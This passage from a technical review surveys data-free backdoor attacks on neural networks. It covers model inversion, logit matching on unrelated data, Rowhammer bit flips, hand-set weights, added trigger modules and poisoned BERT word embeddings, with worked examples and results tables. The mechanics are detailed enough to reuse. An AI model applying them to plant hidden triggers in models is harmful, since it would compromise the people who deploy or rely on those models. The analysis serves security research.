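| Trigger for an inner neuron, same settings | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |

The randomly chosen neuron's activation stayed at 0 however the procedure changed the trigger, so the trigger was effectively an arbitrary pattern. Its success rate on original faces was about half that of the trigger for the well-connected neuron, even though both versions of the attack used computed images for retraining. This suggests that rebuilding the training data is not enough to solve the problem that made fine-tuning fail, and that the attack also needs a trigger to which the model responds strongly.

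An attacker who uses the target's output neuron computes a trigger that directly raises the target's score. No layers come after the output, so there is nothing to retrain, and clean accuracy stays at the unaltered model's 78.0%. The resulting trigger is close to an adversarial example. It worked on only 18.7% of original faces, compared with 100% for the inner-neuron version, so most of that version's success comes from the change to the weights.

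An attacker testing on outside faces could have noticed that the output neuron was a bad choice, but would have seen almost no sign that the randomly chosen neuron was one too. Damage to the main task is just as hard to detect with outside faces. When Liu and colleagues computed the trigger for all the neurons in a layer at once, accuracy on original faces fell by 15.8 points. For outside faces, they instead measured whether the model still produced similar internal features for different pictures of the same person, and this score fell by only 1.0 point. The trigger worked on 53.4% of original faces and 100% of outside ones.

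Liu and colleagues write that they used the original data only to check that the altered models still did their main task. But they also report scores on that data alongside choices such as how many neurons to use.

### How long the attack takes

The attack took less than a day on four of the five models but about three and a half days on VGG-Face, although the paper says it can alter a very complex model "within a single day". Of the 5,230.7 minutes spent on VGG-Face, generating the images took 5,000, retraining took 218 and computing the trigger took 12.7. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues say "several days" and explain that they used a laptop without a graphics processor. The speech and age models took about seven hours each, and the other two less than two hours.

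Rebuilding data from the face model is slow because the attacker has to compute an image for every class. The 5,000 minutes for 2,622 people works out to about 1.9 minutes each, so the agency's ten politicians would take about 20 minutes. Lv and colleagues point to FaceNet, a face model trained on pictures of 8 million people. Computing one image per person would take the same laptop about 29 years. Faster hardware would shorten this, and an attacker could compute many images at once because each is independent. Even so, *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), which reviews inversion methods, describes the computation needed to optimise each input step by step as prohibitive.

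Lv and colleagues compare the 5,230.7 minutes with 14.03 minutes for their own method, which retrains on unrelated public images. The difference reflects hardware as well as method, since they used a server with a modern graphics card. They tried to run the 2018 attack on that server for a fairer comparison, but could not match its published success rate or clean accuracy. Their adaptation may have been at fault, but the failure leaves some doubt about how easily others can repeat the attack. Liu and colleagues released altered models, triggers and computed images, so other researchers can check the results without repeating the inversion.

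### Beyond classifiers, and transfer learning

Lv and colleagues also object that inversion can generate training data only for classifiers. The objection is generally sound, although the driving model appears to be an exception because it produces a steering angle instead of a class. With a classifier, the attacker can compute one input for each output on a fixed list. A model that writes captions or generates pictures has no such list, so it is unclear which inputs would preserve its main task.

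Victims often retrain a downloaded model for a new task. Liu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last two layers of their altered age model to classify gender. On clean faces, the new classifier scored 76.2%, against 76.7% for one made from the unaltered model. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 56.0%, close to guessing between two classes, while the classifier made from the unaltered model still scored 74.8%. As with BadNets, the attacker could still cause errors but not choose the answer, in this case because the original target class no longer existed.

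*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) develops the attack for transfer learning. The attacker alters a published "teacher" model, and the victim copies its early layers unchanged into a "student" model. The attacker builds training inputs in much the same way, starting from an average example and adjusting it until the model confidently assigns it to the chosen class. The attacker also has public data related to the task, which helps them choose neurons and make the backdoor harder to remove.

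The researchers tested models for faces, brain scans and heart recordings. Without any defence, the attack's success rate for faces was 96.8% on original images and 100% on external ones. For two heart models, it was 91.3% and 94.7% on original recordings, and 98.4% and 99.8% on external ones. The external examples for the heart and brain models were the fifth of the dataset that the researchers had set aside. They had the same source and classes as the rest, so unfamiliar sources or classes cannot explain the gap in these models. The gap may mean that a model's answers are harder to change on the examples it learned from.

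The researchers report that generating the inputs remained the slowest step, taking from an hour to days depending on the size of the model.

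## Retraining on unrelated public data

When Liu and colleagues simply fine-tuned VGG-Face on public faces stamped with the trigger, the trigger worked on 36% of the original faces. Five years later, Lv and colleagues attacked a VGG-Face model using pictures from the same public collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Their trigger worked on 100% of the original faces, and clean accuracy fell from 79.08% to 77.22%. They trained the altered model to produce the same outputs as the clean one on public pictures without the trigger, rather than computing replacement images for the people in the training data. This method also works, with small losses, when the public pictures are unrelated to the main task.

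### Copying the clean model's answers

An attacker who downloads the photo agency's model can run it on any picture, such as one of a dog. The dog has no correct label among the ten politicians, but the model still produces ten logits for it. Lv and colleagues use these logits in place of correct answers. With f for the clean model and f′ for the altered one, they minimise

(difference between the logits of f′ and f on clean substitute data) + λ × (triggered substitute inputs that miss the target class)

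The second part is the same as in an ordinary backdoor attack, except that the attacker stamps the trigger on substitute pictures. Lv and colleagues argue that the background matters little here, because the model treats it as noise and learns to connect the trigger with the target.

The first part replaces the missing training data with unrelated pictures, on which the altered model learns to match the clean model's logits. Suppose one politician's logit is 3a + 2b, where a and b are features the network measures in a picture, such as the roundness of an outline and the darkness of its upper edge. A dog with a = 1 and b = 1 gets a logit of 5, and a chair with a = 2 and b = 1 gets 8. Only the weights 3 and 2 produce both logits, so an altered model that matches the clean one on the dog and the chair also gives the right logit, 18, for a photograph of the politician with a = 4 and b = 3. The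 attacker can therefore preserve the model's ability to recognise the politician without having any pictures of them.

The method fails if none of the substitute pictures contain a feature that the main task needs. If b is 0 in every substitute picture, the second weight has no effect on their logits. Training on the trigger could then move this weight from 2 to 0 without raising the first part of the loss, while the politician's logit would drop from 18 to 12. A real network has millions of weights and is not a simple sum, so matching logits on a few thousand pictures limits the damage but cannot rule it out.

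A network is more likely to use the same features for both kinds of data if it represents them in similar ways. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, looked at this in models that identify radio devices by small flaws in their hardware. They plotted signals from two datasets with three devices each. The raw signals formed clearly separate groups, but the gap narrowed considerably after they passed through the model. This fits the explanation, although the plots covered only six devices and two-dimensional plots of this kind can distort distances.

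More direct evidence comes from a test in which Lv and colleagues replaced their loss with the one from BadNets. They used celebrity faces to retrain two models originally trained on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes of objects and animals. The trigger worked on at least 99.95% of images, but accuracy on clean images fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. It is unclear what labels the clean faces had in this test, and no ImageNet label would have been correct for them. Still, the result shows that substitute images do not preserve accuracy on the main task unless the attacker also has suitable target outputs for them.

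### Balancing the two parts of the loss

The attacker still has to choose λ, which Lv and colleagues adjust during training. After each round, they measure how similar the two models' logits are on a separate set of substitute pictures, and how often the trigger works on stamped copies. If the similarity is 0.99 and the success rate is 0.60, they raise λ. If the similarity is 0.90 and the success rate is 0.99, they lower it. Training stops when both are high enough.

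With a fixed λ, the attack lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy by 13.70 points. With the changing λ, the drop was about 1 point, and the success rate was above 99% in both cases. A fixed λ also reduced clean accuracy by 14.03 points on the face model and 10.67 on a traffic-sign model. Lv and colleagues mention only one fixed value, 1, so the comparison does not show that changing λ is better than using a well-chosen fixed value. However, an attacker without the original data would find it hard to tell which fixed value was good.

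They also discard most of the substitute data to save time. For each pair of pictures, they multiply the pixel similarity by the logit similarity. Two pictures with a pixel similarity of 0.9 and a logit similarity of 0.9 score 0.81, so the second adds little. If their logit similarity is 0.1 instead, they score 0.09 and both are worth keeping. They work through the data in batches, repeatedly picking the picture least similar to the last one they picked.

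Discarding 98% of the faces cut the time to alter an ImageNet vision transformer from 71.85 hours to 1.19 hours. Clean accuracy was 78.68% with all the faces and 78.59% with the remaining 2%, and the trigger always worked. Thousands of pictures evidently work almost as well as hundreds of thousands. Lv and colleagues do not compare their selection rule with keeping a random 2%, so it is less clear whether the rule matters. The rule could also keep near-duplicates, since it compares each candidate only with the last picture picked.

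### Results on different kinds of model

Lv and colleagues tested nine models. The last two rows of the table use different scores from the others. The image generator compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Its score measures how closely two images match, with 1 for identical images. The captioning score measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with reference captions. For these two models, "success" is the same score measured against the attacker's chosen image or caption.

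| Main task | Substitute data | Clean score before | Clean score after | Success on main-task inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects, vision transformer | Celebrity faces | 80.56% | 80.22% | 100% |
| ImageNet objects, convolutional network | Celebrity faces | 70.52% | 70.16% | 99.31% |
| Traffic signs | Small photographs of objects and animals | 98.08% | 96.10% | 94.46% |
| Faces | Faces of other people | 79.08% | 77.22% | 100% |
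| CIFAR-10 photographs | Similar photographs, overlaps removed | 90.38% | 89.37% | 99.71% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Sentences from news articles | 83.55% | 81.70% | 100% |
| Income from census records | Records of forest land | 80.62% | 80.65% | 98.19% |
| Rebuilding pictures of clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.962 | 0.928 | 0.942 |
| Captions for photographs | Other captioned photographs | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.777 |

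Lv and colleagues objected that model inversion needs a list of classes to invert. The last two rows show that retraining does not need one, because a copy can be trained to match the outputs of any model. When the trigger was present, the altered captioning model described unrelated photographs as showing a woman holding a cat in her kitchen.

Some of the substitute data are closer to the main task than others. The face model was retrained on other faces, and the captioning model on other captioned photographs. The strongest evidence that unrelated data can work comes from the object classifiers retrained on faces and the income model retrained on forest records. The income result is a little weaker than it looks, because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer for 59.78% of the triggered records. If those answers stayed the same, the backdoor changed the answers for about 95.5%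 of the rest.

A small drop in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in errors. The traffic-sign model lost only 1.98 points of accuracy, but its error rate doubled from 1.92% to 3.90%. Retraining on photographs of animals and furniture may do little to preserve the model's ability to read speed-limit signs, which differ from each other by one or two digits. Lv and colleagues do not report accuracy for each sign, so this explanation is untested.

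For a closer comparison with Liu and colleagues, they also altered VGG-Face using 5,200 public images and a trigger computed by the 2018 method. Clean accuracy was 76.85%, compared with 75.4% in the older attack, and the trigger worked on 96.86% of original faces, compared with 95.5%. The process took about 14 minutes: 97 seconds to discard similar pictures, 25 seconds to compute the trigger and about 12 minutes to retrain. They give a much longer time for the older attack, but that is the time Liu and colleagues reported for a laptop.

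*DBIA*, a 2021 attack on vision transformers by several of the same researchers, provides a fairer timing. It estimates that, on the same graphics card and for a model with 1,000 classes, the 2018 attack takes 83,247 seconds, about 500 times as long as the 166 seconds for DBIA. Avoiding inversion therefore saves a lot of time on models with many classes, but how much depends on how long the attacker trains. Lv and colleagues report 3.58 minutes for altering the ImageNet transformer in one comparison and about 72 minutes in their main results.

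### How much related data helps

Lv and colleagues measured how much related data helps by inserting a backdoor into the same ImageNet transformer using different sets of images. The clean model's accuracy was 80.56%. It fell to 80.54% with 5,000 ImageNet images, five from each class, and to 79.74% with celebrity faces. The related images therefore preserved 0.80 points more accuracy in the transformer, and 0.60 points more in the convolutional network. The trigger worked on more than 99% of images for both networks and both image sets.

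Even this small benefit is uncertain. Lv and colleagues also made collages of four faces, which they consider even further from ImageNet than single faces, yet the transformer altered with these scored 80.22%, better than with single faces. Elsewhere in the paper, the transformer altered with celebrity faces scores 80.22% in one experiment and 78.59% in another. That gap of 1.63 points is about twice the 0.80 points that related data seemed to save. Depending on which figure is right, the benefit of the 5,000 ImageNet images was between 0.3 and 2 points. A victim with 1,000 test pictures would struggle to detect even a 2-point loss.

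Real photographs work much better than noise as substitute data. *DarkHash* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attacked image-search models, which turn each picture into a short string of bits and return the stored pictures with the most similar strings. It also trained the altered model to match the clean one's outputs on 2,000 substitute images. The table gives results for one of the paper's models, which searches a collection of everyday photographs. The search score is high when relevant pictures come first, and the attack score is high when a query containing the trigger brings up the target's pictures first.

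| Substitute data | Search score on clean queries | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 72.0 | – |
| ImageNet photographs | 70.1 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| Random noise, better of two versions | 50.4 | 60.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the backdoors made with noise as effective, but the altered model lost almost a third of its search score. The toy example would lead us to expect this loss, because noise contains few of the edges, textures and shapes that the network has learned to detect, whereas photographs contain them even when their subjects are unrelated to the original training data. An attacker needs substitute data that activate most of the network's features, and ordinary photographs seem to do this for many image tasks. The difference in results between the two sets of photographs varies a lot from model to model, so the table is not good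 evidence that ImageNet is generally better.

Zhou and colleagues also came closest to independently testing Lv and colleagues' method. They adapted an earlier attack, which appears from their description to be this one, and ran it on the same search task. Its attack score was 86.74 on one network and 43.27 on another, compared with 90.33 and 88.45 for their own attack. The original method was designed mainly for models with labelled classes, so the poor result may reflect the adaptation. Still, the result suggests that the method's near-perfect success rates do not automatically carry over to new kinds of model.

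### Changing few weights instead of copying answers

*DBIA* uses unrelated pictures without matching logits. The attacker computes a trigger that draws as much of a vision transformer's attention (the influence that image patches have on each other) as possible, so the rest of the picture has little effect. The attacker then stamps the trigger on 2,000 unrelated pictures, labels them all with the target class, and retrains at most 6% of the model's weights, limiting how far each weight can move to protect performance on the main task.

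On ImageNet, the three transformers tested lost between 1.15 and 2.15 points of clean accuracy, and the trigger worked on 79.25%, 97.38% and 98.20% of images. On CIFAR-10, one model's clean accuracy fell from 99.35% to 96.64%, so it made about five times as many mistakes. The attack did much worse on two convolutional networks, which have no attention mechanism to exploit. One lost more than 12 points and the other 18, and the trigger worked on only about a third of images.

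Lv and colleagues tested the two approaches on the same transformer. Matching logits achieved an attack success rate of 100% and reduced accuracy by 0.43 points, while *DBIA* achieved 79.25% and reduced accuracy by 1.90 points. Limiting the changes to the weights gives some protection, but restricts harmful and harmless changes alike. Matching logits penalises only changes that alter the model's outputs, at least on the substitute data.

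### Using only the attacker's own pictures

The basic version of Wang and colleagues' trigger-free attack uses no substitute data. In their example, Alice wants an access-control system to recognise her as Candy, a registered user. The attacker fine-tunes the model using only photographs of Alice labelled as Candy.

Wang and colleagues also use the same photographs to preserve the model's performance on its main task. They train the altered model to match the clean one's outputs on these photographs and to base its answers on the same regions of each picture. These goals conflict with the backdoor because one part of the loss rewards the model for calling Alice "Candy" and another rewards it for answering as before. When they made the matching too strong, the attack's success rate fell.

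The attacker therefore adds a penalty for changing important weights, equal to the weight's importance times the square of the change. Suppose that raising either of two weights by 1 would help the attack equally, but one has an importance of 10 and the other 0.1. The penalty is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so training mostly changes the second. The attacker has to estimate importance from the photographs of Alice alone, so a weight that matters only for recognising other people could look unimportant.

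Wang and colleagues consider the attack successful if its success rate is comparable to the model's ordinary accuracy. This standard is easy to meet for their CIFAR-100 model, which classified only 63.1% of clean images correctly. They also gave the attacker extra pictures for the matching part. For a face model, other faces from the same collection improved both the attack's success rate and clean accuracy. For CIFAR-100, whose classes range from animals to vehicles, extra pictures hardly helped. They attribute the difference to how alike faces are. Related data may therefore be more useful to an attacker who starts with a few pictures of one person than to one who already has thousands of varied photographs.

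Agarwal, Alomayri and colleagues (2025), in *Data-free backdoor approach in Malware Image Classification Models*, also rely on related data. Their target model classifies malware from program files converted to images. They collect samples from public malware repositories and use the model's logits to choose those that most resemble the original data. They then retrain the model with a loss meant to preserve clean accuracy, and report that up to 99% of triggered samples fooled it. The threat is realistic because public malware is easy to find, but the result is not evidence that unrelated data would work. They also say the result puts "black-box models" at risk, although an attacker can't fine-tune a model without being able to change its weights.

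In *Model Pirating and Backdoor Injection Attacks in Data-Free Setting*, Hu, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a generator to produce samples like the original data, then use the clean model's outputs on these samples to train a separate copy that contains a backdoor. The copy can have a different architecture from the clean model. They test the attack only on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are much simpler tasks than those of the face and object models above.

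### Choosing the target without its data

A classifier has an output for each class, so the attacker can choose a target class without having any examples of it. This is harder for models without class outputs, such as search models. Zhou and colleagues choose a class from the substitute data and train the search model to treat triggered pictures as members of it. They then send triggered queries to the finished system to see which of the victim's pictures it returns. Their tests used 100 queries to identify the target class before measuring the attack score. The attacker can reliably make the model return one kind of picture, but does not choose which kind in advance.

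Zhao and colleagues face the same difficulty with their radio models, because the victim adds the final classifier later. They train the model to give a different preset output for each of several triggers, so that the triggers are likely to lead to different devices once the classifier is added. An attacker who wants to impersonate a particular device has to hope that one of the triggers leads to it.

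### Checking the result without the original data

An attacker needs to know whether the backdoor works and whether the model still performs its main task. With only substitute data, they can measure how often the trigger works on substitute images and how closely the logits of the original and backdoored models agree on those images.

The success rate on substitute data is often an overestimate. All the CIFAR-10 results from Lv and colleagues in the table use the same model.

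| Attack | Success on substitute data | Success on main-task data |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8 × 8 trigger | 99.34% | 99.71% |
| Lv and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 4 × 4 trigger | 74.16% | 51.97% |
| Lv and colleagues, CIFAR-10, two backdoors | 99.33% | 90.44% |
| *DBIA*, ImageNet, first transformer | 99.98% | 79.25% |
| *DBIA*, CIFAR-10, third transformer | 99.06% | 73.37% |

The 51.97% also includes pictures that already belonged to the target class. Without them, the small trigger worked on only about 47% of pictures. In *DBIA*, the attacker stops training once the trigger works on more than 99% of substitute pictures, so they would have no sign that it fails on a fifth or a quarter of the real ones. Liu and colleagues' failed fine-tuning had the same problem.

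Logit similarity was more reliable for Lv and colleagues' own attack. The measure equals 1 when two sets of logits point in the same direction, and for all nine models its value on substitute data was within 0.04 of its value on original data. They conclude that an attacker can use this measure to judge how close the altered model is to the clean one.

The similarity check was misleading for TrojanNet, an attack that attaches a small extra network to the model. The similarity was 0.66 on celebrity faces but 0.97 on ImageNet pictures. Lv and colleagues explain that the extra network wrongly classified many of the unfamiliar faces as triggers. An attacker relying on the faces would have discarded a model that had lost only 0.47 points of accuracy. The check therefore works best for a method that trains the two models to agree on similar substitute data, but a high score is also least surprising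 in that case.

Even an accurate similarity score does not show how much accuracy the model has lost. The traffic-sign model lost 1.98 points of accuracy with a similarity of 0.998 on the original data, while the income model lost none with a similarity of 0.938. A small change in the logits changes the prediction only when the top two classes are nearly tied. If the clean model gives logits of 4, 3.9 and 0, and the altered one gives 3.9, 4 and 0, the similarity is 0.9997 but the prediction is different. The attacker would need labelled data from the main task to count such errors.

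## Editing the weights with a few samples or none

Lv and colleagues need thousands of images to preserve the model's original behaviour. An attacker who changes only a few chosen weights should need less data. Published attacks of this kind use at most 6,000 labelled sentences, and some need only the model file.

### Flipping bits in a running model

Most of the attackers described so far alter a copy of the model and rely on the victim to install it. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, instead target the copy already running, using Rowhammer to change its weights in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, malicious software repeatedly reads parts of a memory chip until a neighbouring bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. The attacker may be able to flip only a limited number of bits, so the backdoor has to work by changing very few weights.

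The models in these experiments store each weight as an eight-bit whole number, with bits worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the second bit turns it into 69, and flipping the first turns it into −123, so a single flip can change a weight a lot.

For CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues give the attacker 128 labelled test images. The attacker first uses them to rank the last-layer weights that feed the target class by how strongly the loss depends on each. The attacker then computes a trigger that strongly activates the neurons behind the top-ranked weights. This step needs no images and closely follows the method of Liu and colleagues. Finally, the attacker retrains only the selected weights on the 128 images, with and without the trigger, and flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

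In the headline result, flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier produced a 92% attack success rate. These flips also cut clean accuracy from 91.9% to 82.28%, more than doubling the model's errors. An owner with 300 labelled test images would expect about 24 errors and see about 53. With 413 flips, clean accuracy fell only to 89.09%, and the trigger worked on 93.23% of images.

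The attack did much worse on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, even though the attacker had 896 images. Clean accuracy fell from 99.56% to 73.87%, and the trigger worked on only 73.81% of images. A version of Liu and colleagues' attack that changed 5,120 weights also performed poorly on both measures. BadNets, which retrained all 11 million weights on poisoned training data, kept clean accuracy at 98.95% and reached 99.98% success, so changing a few weights near the output is evidently not always enough.

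### Bit flips in text models and vision transformers

Lou, Liu and Feng (2023) adapted the method to text classifiers in *TrojText*. Their trigger is a sentence structure. A paraphrasing program rewrites each sentence to fit a fixed pattern, so that "The film was dull" might become "When you watch the film, it is dull". They retrain selected weights so that a rewritten sentence produces nearly the same internal features as a typical sentence of the target class, while ordinary sentences keep the features they had. After each round of training, they restore the original value of any weight that has barely changed, which reduces the number of bit flips needed.

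The paper describes the attack as working without training data, but it uses between 873 and 6,000 labelled sentences from the same source as the test data. The attacker rewrites these sentences to make triggered examples, then uses the examples to rank the weights and retrain the model. In terms of data access, this attacker has a sample from the same distribution, and the sample is not particularly small.

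*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) attacks vision transformers using 384 randomly chosen test images. The attacker uses the images to find the patches of a picture that most affect the target's score, and puts a piece of the trigger in each. The attacker then uses the same images to compute the trigger's pixels and to choose and retrain weights in the last layers.

The table gives results for all three attacks. The "Success before" column shows how often the unaltered model already classified triggered inputs as the target class. Rakin and colleagues do not report this figure.

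| Attack and task | Samples | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 413 | 91.9% | 89.09% | – | 93.23% |
| Lou and colleagues, news topics | 6,000 | 1,046 | 93.00% | 90.41% | 28.49% | 97.57% |
| Lou and colleagues, film reviews | 873 | 611 | 92.25% | 89.81% | 53.94% | 92.59% |
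| Lou and colleagues, offensive posts | 1,324 | 740 | 80.66% | 80.90% | 78.66% | 92.69% |
| Zheng and colleagues, ImageNet | 384 | 345 | 79.47% | 79.12% | 31.23% | 99.64% |

The "before" figures make some of these results less impressive. The news task has four classes and the film task has two, so values near 25% and 50% would be expected if the researchers counted sentences that already belonged to the target class. For offensive posts, the unaltered model already gave the attacker's answer 78.66% of the time. If those answers stayed the same, the flips changed about 66% of the remaining ones, compared with about 97% for news topics.

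In the ImageNet result, images of the target class make up only about one in a thousand, so they cannot explain the 31.23%. The trigger already pushes the unaltered model towards the target, which makes it a positive trigger in Huang and colleagues' sense. The flips account for the other 68 points. On the larger transformers, the trigger alone worked only 6% to 7% of the time, but the finished backdoors still reached almost 99%, so most of the effect comes from the altered weights.

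The model has 22 million weights of eight bits each, or about 176 million bits. Zheng and colleagues describe the 345 flips as "out of 22 millions", which counts weights rather than bits, so the share of bits they flipped is one eighth of what their description implies.

Lou and colleagues also tested their attack on the news classifier with different amounts of data. Before they restored any weights, increasing the data from 2,000 to 6,000 sentences raised clean accuracy after the attack from 90.32% to 92.34% and the success rate from 97.18% to 98.89%.

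### Building a backdoor by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) set the weights directly instead of retraining the network. They use 50 to 250 samples to choose which weights to set.

The attacker first switches off one neuron at a time and measures accuracy on about 100 samples. If accuracy does not fall, the neuron is a candidate, because the main task seems not to depend on it. The attacker then runs the samples through the model with and without the trigger and keeps the candidates whose activations differ most. At first the difference is small. A neuron's activation might lie between 0 and 2 on clean inputs and between 1 and 3 on triggered ones, so an activation of 1.5 could come from either. The attacker increases the weights leading into the chosen neurons, layer by layer, until the two ranges hardly overlap, and finally strengthens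 the connections from these neurons to the target class's logit.

Editing the weights is easier in convolutional networks. Their early layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond wherever it resembles the grid. Hong and colleagues replace a few filters with copies of the trigger's pattern, which respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to most other things.

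On digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% success with 50 samples, while a data-poisoning attack needed at least 1,000 for a comparable rate.

However, the attacker's choice of trigger is limited. For the CIFAR-10 and face models, Hong and colleagues had to adapt the trigger's pattern to the model as well as edit the weights. For the face model, they used a watermark instead of a patch in the corner. The model barely responded to the patch because the corners of its training photographs contained no recognisable faces.

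### One neuron per layer and no data

Cao and colleagues remove the need for samples by making the backdoor so selective that clean inputs have almost no effect on it. They choose one neuron in each layer before the output and connect them into a path from the trigger to the target class. The first neuron acts as a switch that should output a positive number when the trigger is present and exactly 0 otherwise.

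This is possible because a neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to the sum of its weighted inputs and, in the networks that Cao and colleagues attack, then replaces any negative total with 0. Their published example uses a filter that covers nine pixels, with black pixels valued at 0 and white pixels at 1.

| | Filter weights | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 | 1, 1, 0 |
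| Middle row | −0.3, −0.9, 0.6 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Bottom row | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The trigger is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. This gives the highest possible weighted sum, 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.4. If the attacker sets the bias to −2.3, the neuron outputs 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1 on the trigger. A uniform grey patch, with every pixel at 0.5, has a weighted sum of 0.55. Adding the bias gives −1.75, so the neuron outputs 0. A pure white patch gives 1.1 − 2.3 = −1.2, so the output is also 0.

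A clean patch opens the path only if it is almost identical to the trigger. Each pixel that differs from the trigger lowers the sum by the size of the difference times the size of the weight, and the total reduction must stay below 0.1. Changing the centre pixel from black to mid-grey lowers the sum by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If all nine pixels are off by 3% of the brightness range, the sum falls by 3.7 × 0.03 = 0.111, which is also enough to close the path.

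If each pixel's brightness were random and independent of the others, about one patch in 14 billion would activate this switch. For a larger trigger of 4 × 4 pixels, Cao and colleagues calculate a chance of at most about 3 in a billion under similar assumptions.

Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so neither number applies directly. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, which should make a jumble of black and white even rarer. But if all nine weights were negative, the trigger would be solid black, and many photographs contain a black patch. A sliding filter also gives each photograph thousands of chances to match. A direct count is therefore better evidence. Cao and colleagues ran clean test images through ten altered models, and the path opened once in 185,260 trials.

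Each later neuron in the path takes its input only from the previous one and amplifies it, say by a factor of 10. After three such layers, 0.1 has become 100. The last layer adds this to the target's logit and subtracts it from all the others, which easily outweighs a politician's own logit of 12. On a clean photograph the switch outputs 0, which stays 0 through every multiplication, so the path leaves the logits unchanged.

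The attacker can work all this out from the model file, because the weights and the permitted range of brightness determine the trigger, and the trigger determines the bias. The attacker doesn't need to observe how the network responds to a triggered photograph, because nothing outside the trigger affects the switch and the rest of the path depends only on the switch. Liu and colleagues also computed a trigger from the weights, but they left the chosen neuron connected to the rest of the network and needed clean images to repair the side effects.

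The drawback is that the chosen neurons lose their original function. Cao and colleagues prove that when an input does not open the path, the altered model gives exactly the same output as the original model with those neurons deleted. The proof does not show that deleting them is harmless, but they argue that it usually will be because the path uses so few neurons, and they test this by experiment. Their proof that some defences cannot find or remove the backdoor also relies on the path being closed.

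### What the missing data costs

The trigger worked on 100% of images for all ten models that Cao and colleagues attacked. The loss of clean accuracy varied by model.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 96.49% | 95.51% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.03% | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% |
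| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% |

The first network has only 32 neurons before its output layer, so losing one is noticeable. The ImageNet models have far more, but each lost over 2.6 points of accuracy. Cao and colleagues suspect that randomly chosen neurons are more likely to matter on ImageNet because the task is more complex. When Lv and colleagues retrained a different ImageNet network on celebrity faces, it lost 0.36 points. Unrelated pictures may therefore help an attacker preserve about two points of accuracy on a task of this size, but this is a rough estimate because the networks differ.

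The attack is also fast. Altering a ResNet-101 took 0.07 seconds on a graphics card, and every model took less than a second even without one.

The perfect success rate is not very surprising, because the switch responds to a fixed pattern of pixels and the experiments insert that pattern digitally, so every triggered image produces the same output from the switch. A printed trigger seen through a camera would vary in brightness, size and angle. The narrow margin that stops clean photographs from activating the switch could then stop the printed trigger from activating it too, which these experiments do not test.

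The altered weights cause the effect. A 2 × 2 pixel trigger still worked on every image, whereas the best adversarial pattern of that size that Cao and colleagues could compute worked on 9.84%, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

Cao and colleagues left transformers to future work, but Shen and colleagues' 2026 attack covers transformers that classify images. Anyone who publishes a model's weights therefore cannot rely on keeping the training data private to protect either type of image classifier from this kind of attack.

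### Adding a module instead

An attacker can avoid damaging a model's existing neurons by adding new ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) attaches a separate network called TrojanNet, with four layers of eight neurons, to a finished model without changing any of the original weights. TrojanNet takes only a square of 4 × 4 pixels in a fixed position as input. There are 4,368 possible triggers, each a pattern of 5 black and 11 white pixels, so the attacker can assign a different one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

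A final layer combines the two networks' outputs, giving the module a weight of 0.7 and the original model 0.3. When the module recognises a trigger with full confidence, it contributes 0.7 to the class the attacker wants. The original model can contribute at most 0.3 to any other class, so the combined model predicts the attacker's class. Without a trigger, the module is supposed to output 0 for every class, which leaves the original model's ranking of the classes unchanged.

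The attack needs no data from the main task, but the attacker does have to train the module. Tang and colleagues train it to respond to the trigger patterns but not to other black and white patterns or random patches from ordinary photographs. In their tests the triggers always worked, and the original models lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy.

The module stayed silent on at least 99.85% of the patches they tested, but it did much worse on Lv and colleagues' celebrity faces.

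To work without the training data, Cao and colleagues sacrifice a few of the model's neurons but keep its architecture, whereas Tang and colleagues leave the neurons intact and add a branch running from the input to the output. Someone who compares the downloaded model with its published design would see this branch, so the second method suits an attacker whose victims load whatever file they receive and check only its accuracy.

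### Changing one word in a language model

Embeddings make a language model much easier to edit without data. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model stores for each entry in its vocabulary and looks up whenever that entry occurs in the text. Changing the embedding of one rare word cannot affect a sentence that does not contain the word.

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model, by changing only the embedding of a trigger word. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mn". They inserted the trigger into many passages of text and used gradient descent to find an embedding that made the classifier choose the target class.

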